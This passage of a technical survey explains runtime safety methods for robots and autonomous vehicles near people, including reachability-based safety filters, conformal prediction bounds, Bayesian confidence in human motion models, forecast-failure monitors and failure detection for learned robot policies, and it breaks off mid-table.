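Pereira and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed safety zone sized by the standard formula $S = K \times T + C$, where $K$ is the person's speed, $T$ is the time until the robot has stopped and $C$ is how far the person can reach without being detected. They assumed the person moves at 2 m/s. The robot's longest stopping time was 174 ms, and they added 12 ms for the cameras, data transmission, software and control cycle. $C$ was zero because of their motion-capture system, so the zone extended 2 × 0.186 = 0.372 m beyond the robot's workspace. The formula leaves out the robot's movement because the zone enclosed the whole workspace.

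In the study, 28 people fetched jigsaw pieces one at a time from the base of a moving robot. With the fixed zone, the robot stopped whenever someone entered. With speed and separation monitoring, it slowed or stopped only when the person could otherwise have reached it while it was moving. The median robot idle time was 36% lower with monitoring (36.2 s) than with the fixed zone (56.6 s). Both groups took about the same time to finish the puzzle.

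After one trial, the two groups felt about equally safe. After twelve trials over three days, the group with the fixed zone felt safer than the group with monitoring. A robot that keeps moving close to people may therefore seem less safe even when it meets the same standard.

### Safe distances on the road

A car can't apply the factory rule to everyone it passes. At 10 m/s it takes 2.3 s to stop, including 0.3 s before the brakes start to act. A pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 3.7 m in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within 3.7 m of its path, which includes most people on an ordinary pavement.

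Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, instead assumes that other road users stay within reasonable limits. For a car following another in the same lane, it sets this minimum distance:

$$d_{\min} = v_r t_r + \frac{1}{2} a\, t_r^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\, t_r)^2}{2 b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_{\max}}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ is the speed of the front car. The formula assumes that the rear car may accelerate at $a$ during its response time $t_r$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. A negative result means that no minimum distance is needed.

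If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² when both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, and the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time before braking at 5 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 5 + 0.25 + 12.1 − 6.25 = 11.1 m. When the gap falls below this, the rear car has to brake.

RSS also provides a rule for assigning blame, which the pedestrian-crossing study by Koren and colleagues lacked. A car that keeps the required distance and responds correctly is not to blame for a collision. It could still collide with the car in front, because if that car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs about 12.4 m to avoid a collision, which is more than the rule requires.

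The assumptions are harder to choose for a pedestrian at a kerb. If the rule assumes that people on the pavement stay there, the car can drive past normally, but the rule will fail when someone steps out late. Any assumption between that one and the 3.7 m worst case is itself a model of human behaviour.

### Verifying a stop before every movement

A robot arm can afford more cautious assumptions, because it can stop within a fraction of a second. SARA shield, a safety filter for robot arms, assumes that people can move in any direction up to a maximum speed. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe how it checks each movement:

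1. Take one short step of the motion that the controller wants, and add a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a complete stop along the same path.
2. Calculate the space that the arm could occupy from now until it has stopped.
3. Calculate everywhere each part of the person's body could be during the same time. If the limit is 1.6 m/s and the arm needs 0.5 s, a hand could be anywhere within 0.8 m of its present position.
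4. If the two regions don't overlap, carry out the step.
5. If they do overlap, carry out the braking manoeuvre from the last successful check.

Engineers call the calculation in steps 2 and 3 reachability analysis. The exact regions are generally impossible to calculate, so SARA shield uses simpler shapes that enclose them. This approximation can cause unnecessary stops, but it can't cause SARA shield to miss a collision that is possible under the assumptions.

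The safety argument works by induction. The arm starts from a complete stop, which counts as safe. It moves only after the filter has verified both the next step and a stop from the end of that step. If the next check fails, the arm uses the stop that the filter has already verified. The arm therefore always has a safe stop available, whatever the controller requests, even if it is an untested neural network.

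By default, SARA shield stops the arm before anyone can touch it. This makes some tasks impossible, such as handing over an object. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for training robots to work with people, uses a different mode for handovers, in which the arm slows to 5 mm/s before any possible contact.

Thumm and colleagues replaced this very low speed with limits on impact energy. Experiments they cite found that safe contact forces can be up to 20 times higher when a person is free to move away than when the robot clamps them against a surface. The filter therefore uses reachability analysis to check whether clamping is possible, and slows the arm until its kinetic energy is below the limit for that type of contact and body part. The method limits the initial impact, so a robot that could keep pressing on someone needs an additional reaction to release them.

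All of these checks depend on the robot measuring the person's position with a known maximum error and delay. In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which would be impractical in many workplaces.

### Replacing the worst case with a statistical bound

A later version of SARA shield uses ordinary cameras and predicts where the person is likely to move. In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network that uses two seconds of the person's movement to predict the positions of 13 joints over the next 0.4 s, with an uncertainty estimate for each joint.

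They turned these predictions into regions using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set an error bound. The bound holds with a chosen probability if new cases resemble the held-out examples. For each held-out example, they divided the prediction error by the predicted uncertainty. They then found a value that at least 99.99% of these ratios did not exceed. If that value were 6 and the network estimated an uncertainty of 3 cm for a wrist, the wrist's region would be a sphere with a radius of 18 cm. The worst-case rule, at 2 m/s for 0.4 s, adds 80 cm to the radius.

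The filter otherwise works as before, with the predicted regions in place of the worst-case ones. Thumm and colleagues compared three versions on recorded human movement:

| How the filter predicts the person | Median volume of a region | Joint positions outside their region | Upper limit on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, 2 m/s in any direction | 0.686 m³ | 5 in a million | 1.6 in 10 million |
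| Conformal, separate bound for each joint and moment | 0.090 m³ | 160 in a million | 9.5 in 10 million |
| Conformal, one bound for all joints and moments | 0.413 m³ | 1 in a million | 0.2 in 10 million |

The separate bounds produced regions 7.6 times smaller than the worst-case rule, so the robot could work much closer to people. The limit on dangerous failures was about six times higher, but still below one in a million per hour, a threshold standards commonly set for robots working with people. The single bound gave the lowest failure limit. Its typical region was also smaller than the worst-case one, but its largest regions were about twice as large.

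The original filter rules out a collision as long as the person stays within the speed limit and the measurements are accurate enough. The conformal filter's guarantee is only probabilistic, because it allows a joint to leave its region occasionally. Its 99.99% target applies to each joint at each moment, and a single forecast covers 13 joints at 10 moments, so the chance of at least one miss in a forecast can be much higher than 1 in 10,000. The miss rate for individual joint positions was also above the target, at 1.6 in 10,000.

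Most of these misses are harmless because the robot is somewhere else. To estimate how many would be dangerous, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random combinations of human position and robot motion. Four led to a collision that the filter did not prevent. In this simulated workplace, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour. If someone spent 30 minutes per hour in its path and the risk rose in proportion, the limit would be about 12 in a million, well above the threshold.

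The bounds came from recordings of one person and the test data from recordings of another. Thumm and colleagues also excluded any test movement faster than 2 m/s, so the results do not show how the predictor handles a sudden lunge. The recorded people were not reacting to the robot. When the system detects an unfamiliar image or movement, it reuses an earlier prediction, and the conformal bound does not cover reused predictions. The next section covers such signs that a human model no longer fits.

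Speed is another concern, because the complete calculation took a median of 66 ms on a powerful graphics card, while the cameras delivered a new image every 40 ms. Thumm and colleagues list real-time guarantees as future work. They also state that their failure limit is necessary but not sufficient for certification, partly because the system has no backup hardware. In their tests, a real robot arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but they do not report the number of tests.

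### Moving through a crowd

Worst-case regions are even less practical for a robot walking through a crowd, where they would soon cover every route. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) presents a navigation system that instead adjusts the error bound on its pedestrian forecasts as it observes people. The system compares each past forecast with what the pedestrians did, raising the bound after a miss and lowering it slightly after a success. With a target miss rate of 10%, a miss raises the bound nine times as much as a success lowers it, so the two balance when one forecast in ten misses. A further term raises the bound faster when misses accumulate.

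The planner first looks for an efficient route on which coming close to people is costly but not forbidden. A separate monitor then checks the route against this condition for every pedestrian and every future step:

$$\text{predicted clearance} \;\ge\; \text{required clearance} + \text{error bound} + \text{reserve}$$

Clearance is the distance between the centres of the robot and the pedestrian, minus their radii of 0.35 m and 0.25 m. If the predicted distance between centres is 1.5 m, the clearance is 0.9 m. With a required clearance of 0.2 m, an error bound of 0.5 m and no reserve, the route needs 0.7 m, so it passes the check with a margin of 0.2 m.

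If the route fails its check, the monitor tries a small set of alternatives, such as slowing down or braking while turning. If none of these passes, the robot brakes anyway and records that it had no verified action. SARA shield treats a complete stop as safe by definition, but a robot that stops in a crowd may still be in someone's way.

CoCoNav's guarantee covers the long-run average. The share of steps with too little clearance stays below the sum of the target miss rate, the share of steps with an undetected pedestrian, the share with no verified action, and a term that shrinks over time. A 5% target would allow three seconds of violations in a minute, and those seconds could be consecutive.

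The shrinking term also falls very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. With a tuning constant of 1 and 50 steps per second, it still adds about 20 percentage points after a minute and about 13 after an hour. A smaller constant would tighten the limit, but the limit would still be of little use for predicting the next encounter.

Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in simulated crowds of 4, 8 and 12 pedestrians, with 10 runs for each combination of crowd size and walking pattern. CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. With eight pedestrians walking towards the robot, it finished in 39 s on average without a collision, whereas an earlier conformal planner took 102 s and never finished within the time limit.

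Ten collision-free runs are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26%. In one setting, CoCoNav collided in 10% of runs in the main comparison and 20% in a later one, yet its success rate was 100% in both because reaching the goal counted as success even after a collision. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot. They acknowledge that the error bound ignores mistakes in detecting people.

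### What the guarantee depends on

A filter can only protect a person whom the robot has detected. If the cameras miss the pedestrian at the kerb, the monitor has no region to check and will approve every command. The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot. The car's 13 m stopping distance assumes a dry road. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s² of braking, the car needs almost 20 m, so a stop that the monitor verified from 14 m away would end in a collision.

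In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how well such assumptions hold on a real robot. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the arms of a humanoid robot standing in front of two electrical switches. The robot had to operate one switch without touching the other. Before each series of attempts, the robot used its head camera to build a map of the switches and the wall, which then stayed fixed.

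The filter used a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot can approach a boundary. The boundary was 5 cm from the protected switch, and in each 20 ms cycle the tool could cover at most 35% of its remaining distance to the boundary. A tool that started 5 cm from the boundary could get no closer than 3.25 cm after one cycle, 2.11 cm after two and 1.37 cm after three. The filter passed safe commands unchanged and replaced unsafe ones with the closest permitted command. If the operator kept pushing at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting pose and waited for permission to continue.

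The operator made 12 attempts, with the robot standing in one of two positions. In each, they tried to operate the target switch and then deliberately moved the tool towards the other one. The robot never operated or accidentally touched the wrong switch, and it operated the correct one in 10 attempts. In the other two, the operator had changed the target to the switch that the arm could not properly reach. The filter altered 8.45% of commands in the first position and 26.78% in the second, where the robot stood closer to the wall. The intervention rate therefore depends on the setting and doesn't measure how safe the operator or controller is.

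The arm's measured position lagged slightly behind its commands and crossed the boundary by up to 1 mm, well within the 5 cm margin. The control loop missed its 20 ms target 461 times, and the slowest cycle took 36.8 ms. These delays made little difference near a fixed switch, but a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move an extra 2.7 cm during the longest one.

The fallback had problems too. In one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of the protected switch's mapped box, where the filter could no longer calculate its limits. The software had no timeout, so the arm held still for 61 s until the operator intervened. At another standing position that the team considered, the starting pose was only 4.92 cm from the protected switch, so returning there would have left the arm inside the boundary. The team added a check that the starting pose is at least 10 cm from the switch.

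Liu and colleagues tested outdated maps only in simulation, where the robot had to press a button on a panel. Without updating the map, they moved the panel by 3 cm in one run and rotated it by 5° in another. The robot pressed the button in the first run but not in the second. Neither error caused unsafe contact, but one run of each doesn't show that outdated maps are generally harmless. A map that placed a protected object too far away could let the tool hit that object.

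### Driving safely and failing the mission

A monitor enforces only the rules that engineers give it. A car that stops for everyone at a kerb may avoid collisions but never reach its destination. Tsai and Hariri studied a related problem in a driving simulator by making the planner issue faulty commands that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much of the fuel budget. Such commands can make the mission impossible even if they are safe at every moment.

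Tsai and Hariri ran 108 faulty missions with each method. Without a monitor, 44% succeeded. A Simplex-style monitor that checked only driving safety also achieved 44% and detected none of the mission faults, as expected, since it had no information about checkpoints or fuel. Adding a monitor that predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible increased success to 73%. Success was 52% when this monitor predicted one step ahead and 72% when it predicted four, and longer predictions added almost nothing.

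The monitor checked for the same three kinds of fault that Tsai and Hariri had introduced, so the improvement may not extend to other planning errors. In missions without faults, the four-step version of the monitor also rejected 8% of commands that would have been feasible.

The fallback was the weakest part of the system. It slowed the car and kept it in its lane, so it could not return the car to a checkpoint it had already passed. The monitor had activated the fallback in all 30 missions that still failed, and 24 of those also included a driving-safety failure. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of the failures by leaving the car less room to recover.

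## How can a robot notice that its model of a person is wrong?

A car can't brake for every pedestrian at a kerb, so its controller has to rely on a forecast of what each one will do. The controller can guard against a wrong forecast by comparing it with what the pedestrian does, driving normally while the two agree and more cautiously when they diverge. This works only if the divergence becomes clear while the car can still stop.

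### Treating apparent rationality as an unknown

Many human models assume that people pursue a goal fairly efficiently. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, use a common version in which a person at position $x$ takes action $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid x; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u;\theta)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u';\theta)}}$$

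Here $\theta$ is the person's assumed goal and $Q$ measures how well an action serves it. For someone at $x$ walking to a point $g$, a step $u$ has the value $Q(x,u;g) = -\lVert u \rVert - \lVert x+u-g \rVert$, which is higher when the length of the step plus the distance still to go is smaller. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the person favours the best actions.

Suppose a person is 5 m from their goal and can take a 1 m step in one of four directions:

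| Step | $Q$ | Probability at $\beta = 0.05$ | At $\beta = 1$ | At $\beta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −5.0 | 26% | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Left | −6.1 | 25% | 18% | below 0.01% |
| Right | −6.1 | 25% | 18% | below 0.01% |
| Away from the goal | −7.0 | 24% | 8% | below 0.01% |

Researchers usually call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient. Fisac and colleagues instead treat it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person, because someone who looks irrational may have a good reason that the model leaves out. A person might step sideways to avoid spilled coffee that the robot hasn't detected.

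The robot doesn't know $\beta$, so it assigns a probability $b(\beta)$ to each of about ten possible values. After every observed action, it updates them by Bayes' rule:

$$b^{t+1}(\beta) = \frac{P(u^t \mid x^t; \beta, \theta)\; b^t(\beta)}{\sum_{\hat\beta} P(u^t \mid x^t; \hat\beta, \theta)\; b^t(\hat\beta)}$$

A step towards the goal makes high values of $\beta$ more probable, while a sideways step makes them much less probable because it would almost never happen at $\beta = 10$. If the person might have one of several goals, the robot can update the probabilities of the goals and of $\beta$ together.

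The robot calculates step by step where the person could be for each value of $\beta$, then averages the results, weighted by the probabilities $b(\beta)$. The forecast is a narrow band leading to the goal when high values of $\beta$ have most of the probability, and it spreads in all directions when low values do. The planner rejects routes with a collision probability above 1%, so it usually has to leave more room when the forecast widens.

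The planner estimates a route's collision probability as the highest probability at any single moment. If the probability is 0.8% at each of three moments, the planner allows the route, although the total risk could be as high as 2.4%. Fisac and colleagues accept this optimistic estimate because the robot keeps replanning as new observations arrive.

### The quadcopter demonstration

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. They replayed each walk to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a goal in the same room. One version of the controller updated $\beta$, while two others fixed it at 0.05 and 10.

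When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew about, all three versions were about equally safe and fast. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than both fixed versions, which came closer to people. When people walked to two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which was not on the robot's list of goals, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

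Surprisingly, constant low confidence was not the safest choice near the spill. This may be because a forecast spread over the whole room puts little probability in any one place, so a route close to the person can stay below the 1% limit. Worst-case reachable sets don't have this weakness, because they keep the robot out of every position the person could reach.

Fisac and colleagues also flew a small real quadcopter around a walking person. Their method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the people in the replayed recordings could not react. The planner limited the quadcopter to 0.25 m/s in each direction, so it moved only a few centimetres while evidence accumulated, whereas the car at the kerb covers 1 m every tenth of a second.

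### How long the evidence takes at the kerb

In a simple version of the car's method, the human model either fits the pedestrian or doesn't, and trust is the probability that it fits. Suppose trust starts at 95% and the car observes the pedestrian ten times a second. Once the pedestrian starts to step out, each observation is 2.5 times as likely if the model doesn't fit as if it does.

The calculation is easiest with odds. Trust of 95% means odds of 19 to 1 that the model fits, and each observation divides these odds by 2.5:

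$$\text{odds after } n \text{ observations} = \frac{19}{2.5^n}, \qquad \text{trust} = \frac{\text{odds}}{1 + \text{odds}}$$

| Observations | Time | Trust | Distance left if the step begins at 20 m | Distance left if it begins at 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 95% | 20 m | 15 m |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 88% | 19 m | 14 m |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 75% | 18 m | 13 m |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 55% | 17 m | 12 m |
| 4 | 0.4 s | 33% | 16 m | 11 m |
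| 5 | 0.5 s | 16% | 15 m | 10 m |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 7% | 14 m | 9 m |
| 7 | 0.7 s | 3% | 13 m | 8 m |

If the monitor brakes when trust drops below 5%, it needs seven observations. By then, a car that starts 20 m away has exactly the 13 m it needs to stop. A car that starts 15 m away has to brake after two observations, when trust is still about 75%.

Braking at 80% trust would save the pedestrian at 15 m, but the car would also brake for many people who only lean forward to look up the road. Fisac and colleagues' planner faces the same trade-off, although it has no threshold for trust. Suppose the narrow forecast gives a 0% chance that the pedestrian will be in the car's path and the wide forecast gives 5%. The collision probability is 0.25% at the start, 0.58% after one observation and 1.24% after two. The last figure exceeds the 1% limit, so the car brakes in time from 15 m, but it would also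 brake for anyone who made two similar movements and stayed on the kerb.

Earlier behaviour that fits the model can also delay the alarm. Suppose the pedestrian first stands still for a second, and each of those ten observations is 2.5 times more likely if the model is right than if it is wrong. The odds that the model is right rise from 19 to about 181,000, and trust then falls below 5% only after 17 contrary observations, or 1.7 s. Fisac and colleagues limit this effect by moving the probabilities slightly closer together between updates, so that older observations count for less.

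The calculation treats every observation as independent evidence. Observations taken 0.1 s apart share much of the same movement and often the same measurement error, so seven of them may provide less evidence than seven independent ones. Observing more often would not solve this, because the person moves less between observations and each one is then weaker evidence. In the four-direction example, a 1 m step away from the goal practically rules out $\beta = 10$, but a 10 cm step in the same direction is only 3.4 times as likely at $\beta = 0.05$ as at $\beta = 10$.

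### A faster implementation

The original calculation has to cover every position a person could reach, which limited earlier demonstrations to one or two people and slow robots. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with 8,192 simulated particles, each representing one possible future. For each particle, the program draws a goal and a value of $\beta$ according to their current probabilities, draws an action, moves the particle and repeats. A graphics card moves all the particles at once, and the number of particles in each part of the room gives the forecast.

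Forecasting ten steps for one person took 8 ms on a graphics card, which Lu and colleagues report is 300 times faster than a simple version on an ordinary processor. A compiled version on the ordinary processor took 229 ms, about 29 times as long as on the graphics card. In the kerb example, the car would travel 2.2 m in the 221 ms saved. The pedestrian would still have to move far enough to provide evidence that the car's model was wrong.

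Lu and colleagues tested the method on a wheeled robot in a 9.6 by 5.4 m room, with a fixed camera tracking people 30 times a second. With five people and 21 possible goals, the system made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 m/s. With two people and a different planner, it made 45 forecasts a second and the robot reached 1.1 m/s. The planner heavily penalised positions with a collision probability of 10% or more, a much looser limit than the 1% in the quadcopter study.

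At first, the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space and made the robot too cautious. Lu and colleagues therefore gave fast movements almost no probability when the camera detected that someone was standing still. This may be reasonable for a slow robot in a room, but for a person standing at the kerb, it would remove the fast movement that the car has to anticipate.

They report near misses, without saying how many, and attribute them to tracking errors and to models of people that didn't fit their behavior. They also observed that people often changed their movements in response to the robot, which the method does not model.

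### Spotting a bad forecast before the person moves

A monitor could react sooner if it detected a bad forecast before the person's behaviour contradicted it. Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, compared several ways to do this in an early controlled test with recorded traffic. They trained a neural network to forecast the next 30 time steps of a vehicle's movement from the previous ten. They trained it on vehicles leaving a roundabout by a single exit and tested it on vehicles using all the exits.

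On new examples from the training exit, the network's forecasts were wrong by 0.53 m on average. Across all exits, the error rose to 2.96 m. Some forecasts turned sharply towards the exit in the training data or passed through obstacles. A second predictor assumed that drivers plan their route to make progress, avoid collisions and stay in lane. Its error rose only from 0.72 m to 0.80 m. Sun and colleagues therefore used the network by default and tested five ways to decide when to switch to the second predictor:

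- An ensemble of five networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, triggered a switch when their forecasts disagreed.
- A discriminator, similar to the one in RIGID, judged whether the vehicle's recent movement resembled the training data.
- A classifier judged whether the forecast itself looked wrong. It had learned from cases in which the network made unusually large errors on its own training data.
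- Two online checks compared the forecast with the vehicle's actual movement, one after 5 time steps and the other after 30.

| Method | Correct decisions, training exit | Correct decisions, all exits | Forecast error, training exit | Forecast error, all exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | not applicable | not applicable | 0.53 m | 2.96 m |
| Second predictor only | not applicable | not applicable | 0.72 m | 0.80 m |
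| Ensemble | 82% | 83% | 0.55 m | 1.27 m |
| Discriminator | 75% | 85% | 0.52 m | 0.91 m |
| Classifier | 85% | 85% | 0.54 m | 0.68 m |
| Online check, 5 steps | 68% | 89% | 0.49 m | 0.82 m |
| Online check, 30 steps | 100% | 100% | 0.42 m | 0.62 m |

The ensemble often failed because its members made the same mistake and so agreed. Sun and colleagues suggest that the shared training method led the members to similar solutions. The classifier did better because it learned signs of a bad forecast, such as a path that leaves the road or ignores a stop sign, and these signs also applied at other exits. It would probably not help with the pedestrian at the kerb, because a forecast that someone will wait there looks ordinary.

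The 30-step check was perfect because the forecast covers only 30 steps. By the time the check finishes, it has measured the error that the other methods are meant to predict. If each step lasts 0.1 s, the check takes 3 s, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 30 m. The 5-step check takes 0.5 s, so the car could stop in time only if it was at least 18 m away when the pedestrian stepped out.

Across all exits, only the classifier and the 30-step check had a lower error than always using the second predictor. The ranking was less clear in two further tests. On new maps, all the switching methods tested beat both predictors alone. When Sun and colleagues added noise to the observed positions, the network's error reached 7.09 m, and switching with the classifier was about as accurate as always using the second predictor (1.06 m against 1.04 m).

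Sun and colleagues recommend an online check as a backup to a faster method. They did not test how switching would affect the robot's own behaviour.

### Raising an alarm only when the error matters

Checks on forecast accuracy can also raise alarms over harmless errors, such as when the pedestrian walks away from the kerb. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) avoid such alarms by comparing costs instead of positions. The planner already calculates a cost for each possible future, and this cost rises when the car comes close to people or other vehicles.

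Suppose the predictor produces 20 possible futures for the pedestrian. In 19, the pedestrian waits, and the planner's cost one second from now is between 1 and 3. In the other, the pedestrian edges forward and the cost is 5. One second later, the monitor calculates the cost from where the pedestrian actually is. If they have walked away, which none of the futures predicted, the cost might be 1, and the monitor raises no alarm. If they have stepped into the road, the cost might be 9, and the monitor raises an alarm because this is higher than in any of the 20 futures. Regret, the measure that Nakamura and colleagues apply to logs, also ignores harmless errors, but this check runs during the encounter.

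#### What the error bounds cover

Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share $p$ of the costs that the predictor considered possible. The monitor has only $M$ sampled futures, so it must estimate whether the observed cost lies in that top share. It arranges the sampled costs from lowest to highest and raises an alarm if the observed cost is at least as high as the one in position $M-n$. With $n = 0$, the observed cost has to reach the highest sample. The probabilities of the two possible mistakes satisfy

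$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}, \qquad P(\text{miss}) \le \sum_{i=n+1}^{M} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}$$

The first sum is the probability that at most $n$ samples fall in the top share, and the second is the probability that more than $n$ do. Exactly one of these must happen, so the two bounds add up to 1. With $p = 5\%$, $n = 0$ and 59 samples, the false-alarm bound is $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%, but the bound on misses is 95.2%, which is useless. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof and show that the monitor can keep both rates low in practice.

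The bounds also cover only errors caused by the limited number of samples. A "false alarm" here means that the observed cost was not in the predictor's top 5%, so the situation may still have been unsafe.

#### How often the alarms were right

Farid and colleagues tested the monitor on 260 driving scenarios containing 2,568 forecast periods. They inspected plots of each period and labelled 3.5% as containing a forecast error that mattered to the car. These are the results at each monitor's best setting:

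| What triggers the alarm | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost higher than predicted | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Short time to collision | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Collision possible if the other road user is hostile | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Movement that the predictor considered unlikely | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor trigger. Even the cost-based monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because only about 90 of the 2,568 periods contained a harmful error. It would catch about 83 of those 90 but raise about 208 false alarms, so roughly five in every seven alarms would be false.

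Choosing the best setting also required the labels. When Farid and colleagues used only the formula to set the monitor, with a 5% bound on misses, it missed 13.9%. They explain that the labellers counted some errors as harmful even though the cost was not in the predictor's top 5%. The best setting corresponded to roughly the top 35%.

The monitors were also run on collision-free recordings of human drivers. An alarm based on unlikely movement went off in 58.5% of forecast periods, compared with 5.4% or 6.4% for the cost-based monitor, depending on its setting. One of the cost-based monitor's alarms came in a scene closely matching the running example, where the predictor forecast that a pedestrian near a crossing would stand still, but the pedestrian moved quickly towards the car. The monitor that assumed a hostile road user raised no alarm in that scene.

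The cost check takes less than 0.1 ms and can raise an alarm after one unusual measurement instead of waiting for seven, but this also makes it sensitive to a single bad measurement. Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several anomalies before an alarm, which would bring back some of the delay.

### Detecting a lasting change in forecast errors

Later tests treat the problem as change detection. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) evaluates monitors by how long they take to detect that forecast errors have changed and how often they raise an alarm when nothing has changed. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence:

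$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right)$$

Here $f(\epsilon_t)$ is the probability density of the latest forecast error under normal conditions, and $g(\epsilon_t)$ is its density after a change. In the kerb example, each observation would add $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.92, and a threshold of 5.9 would again trigger an alarm after seven observations. The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good forecasts doesn't delay a later alarm.

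Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that normal forecast errors switch between a low and a high level, depending on the traffic. Their monitor adjusts its alarm threshold to the current level. They tested it on recorded movements that they had altered to cause forecast errors. The monitor detected the change in 8.2 steps when it was given the new distribution of errors, and in 12.4 steps when it wasn't. At ten steps a second, the car would have to be 21 to 25 m away to stop in time.

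The false-alarm rate in that test was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm every 29 steps on average, or about every three seconds. In a separate simulation in which the error level tended to persist, false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart and the delay was 11.2 steps.

Noticing a wrong model is especially difficult in places with many pedestrians, where sudden rises in prediction error are routine. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, estimated that the error level switched with a probability of 0.91 per step in such places, compared with 0.15 when cars followed each other on a highway. Their newer monitor uses pairs of consecutive errors, so it can detect changes in the pattern of switching as well as in the size of the errors.

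Raising the alarm threshold provably increases the time between false alarms exponentially, while the limit on the detection delay grows only in proportion to the threshold. In tests, the delay was about 17 steps. When set to detect 95% of the changes, the monitor also flagged 24% of normal cases on highways and 39% in dense city traffic. The error in a whole forecast is known only once the forecast period has ended, and the reported delays do not appear to include that wait. Neither study connected the alarm to a fallback.

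These monitors are too slow for a pedestrian who steps out 15 m ahead, but they could detect that the car has entered an area where its forecasts are unreliable. Slowing down there would give the faster checks more time. At 7 m/s, the car travels 2.1 m before the brakes take hold and another 4.9 m before it stops, or 7 m in total. If the next pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car has time for 11 observations instead of two, so trust would fall below 5% before it has to brake.

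## How well do runtime monitors work on learned robot policies?

The monitors in the previous section need a forecast of a person's movement, which many learned policies don't produce. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a learned policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction, such as "push the chair under the table". Engineers train it on demonstrations, so they don't have to define the task in measurable terms. A rule-based monitor would need that definition, including how straight the chair must travel and how to measure this from an image. A safety filter such as SARA shield can still stop the arm before it reaches a person, but it can't detect that the arm is about to drop a cup.

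Monitors for learned policies look for indirect signs of trouble. Some check whether successive actions contradict each other, or whether the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) look unfamiliar. Others estimate how far the task has progressed or use a second model to judge the scene.

### Sentinel: contradictory plans and stalled tasks

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) combines two of these signs in a monitor called Sentinel. The paper tests it on policies that plan 16 actions at a time but carry out only the first four or eight before planning again, so successive plans overlap by 12 or eight actions. If nothing unexpected happens, the plans should agree where they overlap. A robot whose plans alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right may hit it.

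Two plans can also differ by chance, because the policy chooses at random among several good ways to do the task. Sentinel therefore samples 32 or 256 plans each time and measures the statistical distance between the old set and the new one. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Either a sudden change of plan or a long period of mild jitter can trigger the alarm.

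The threshold is the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for the real robot. If new runs resemble these, about 5% of successful runs should cause a false alarm. Ten runs are too few to guarantee that rate, because a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding all ten totals.

A policy can also fail while its plans stay consistent, for example by standing still or putting an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a video of the run to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The model also receives a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and decides whether the robot is failing. Agia and colleagues queried it twice per run. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does.

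They tested Sentinel on three simulated tasks (pushing a T-shaped block into place, closing a box and covering an object with a cloth) and on a real robot that pushed a chair under a table. They caused failures by changing the size or position of the objects. These are the results for boxes of unfamiliar sizes, with a time limit of 24 s, and for the chair:

| Task | Detector | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
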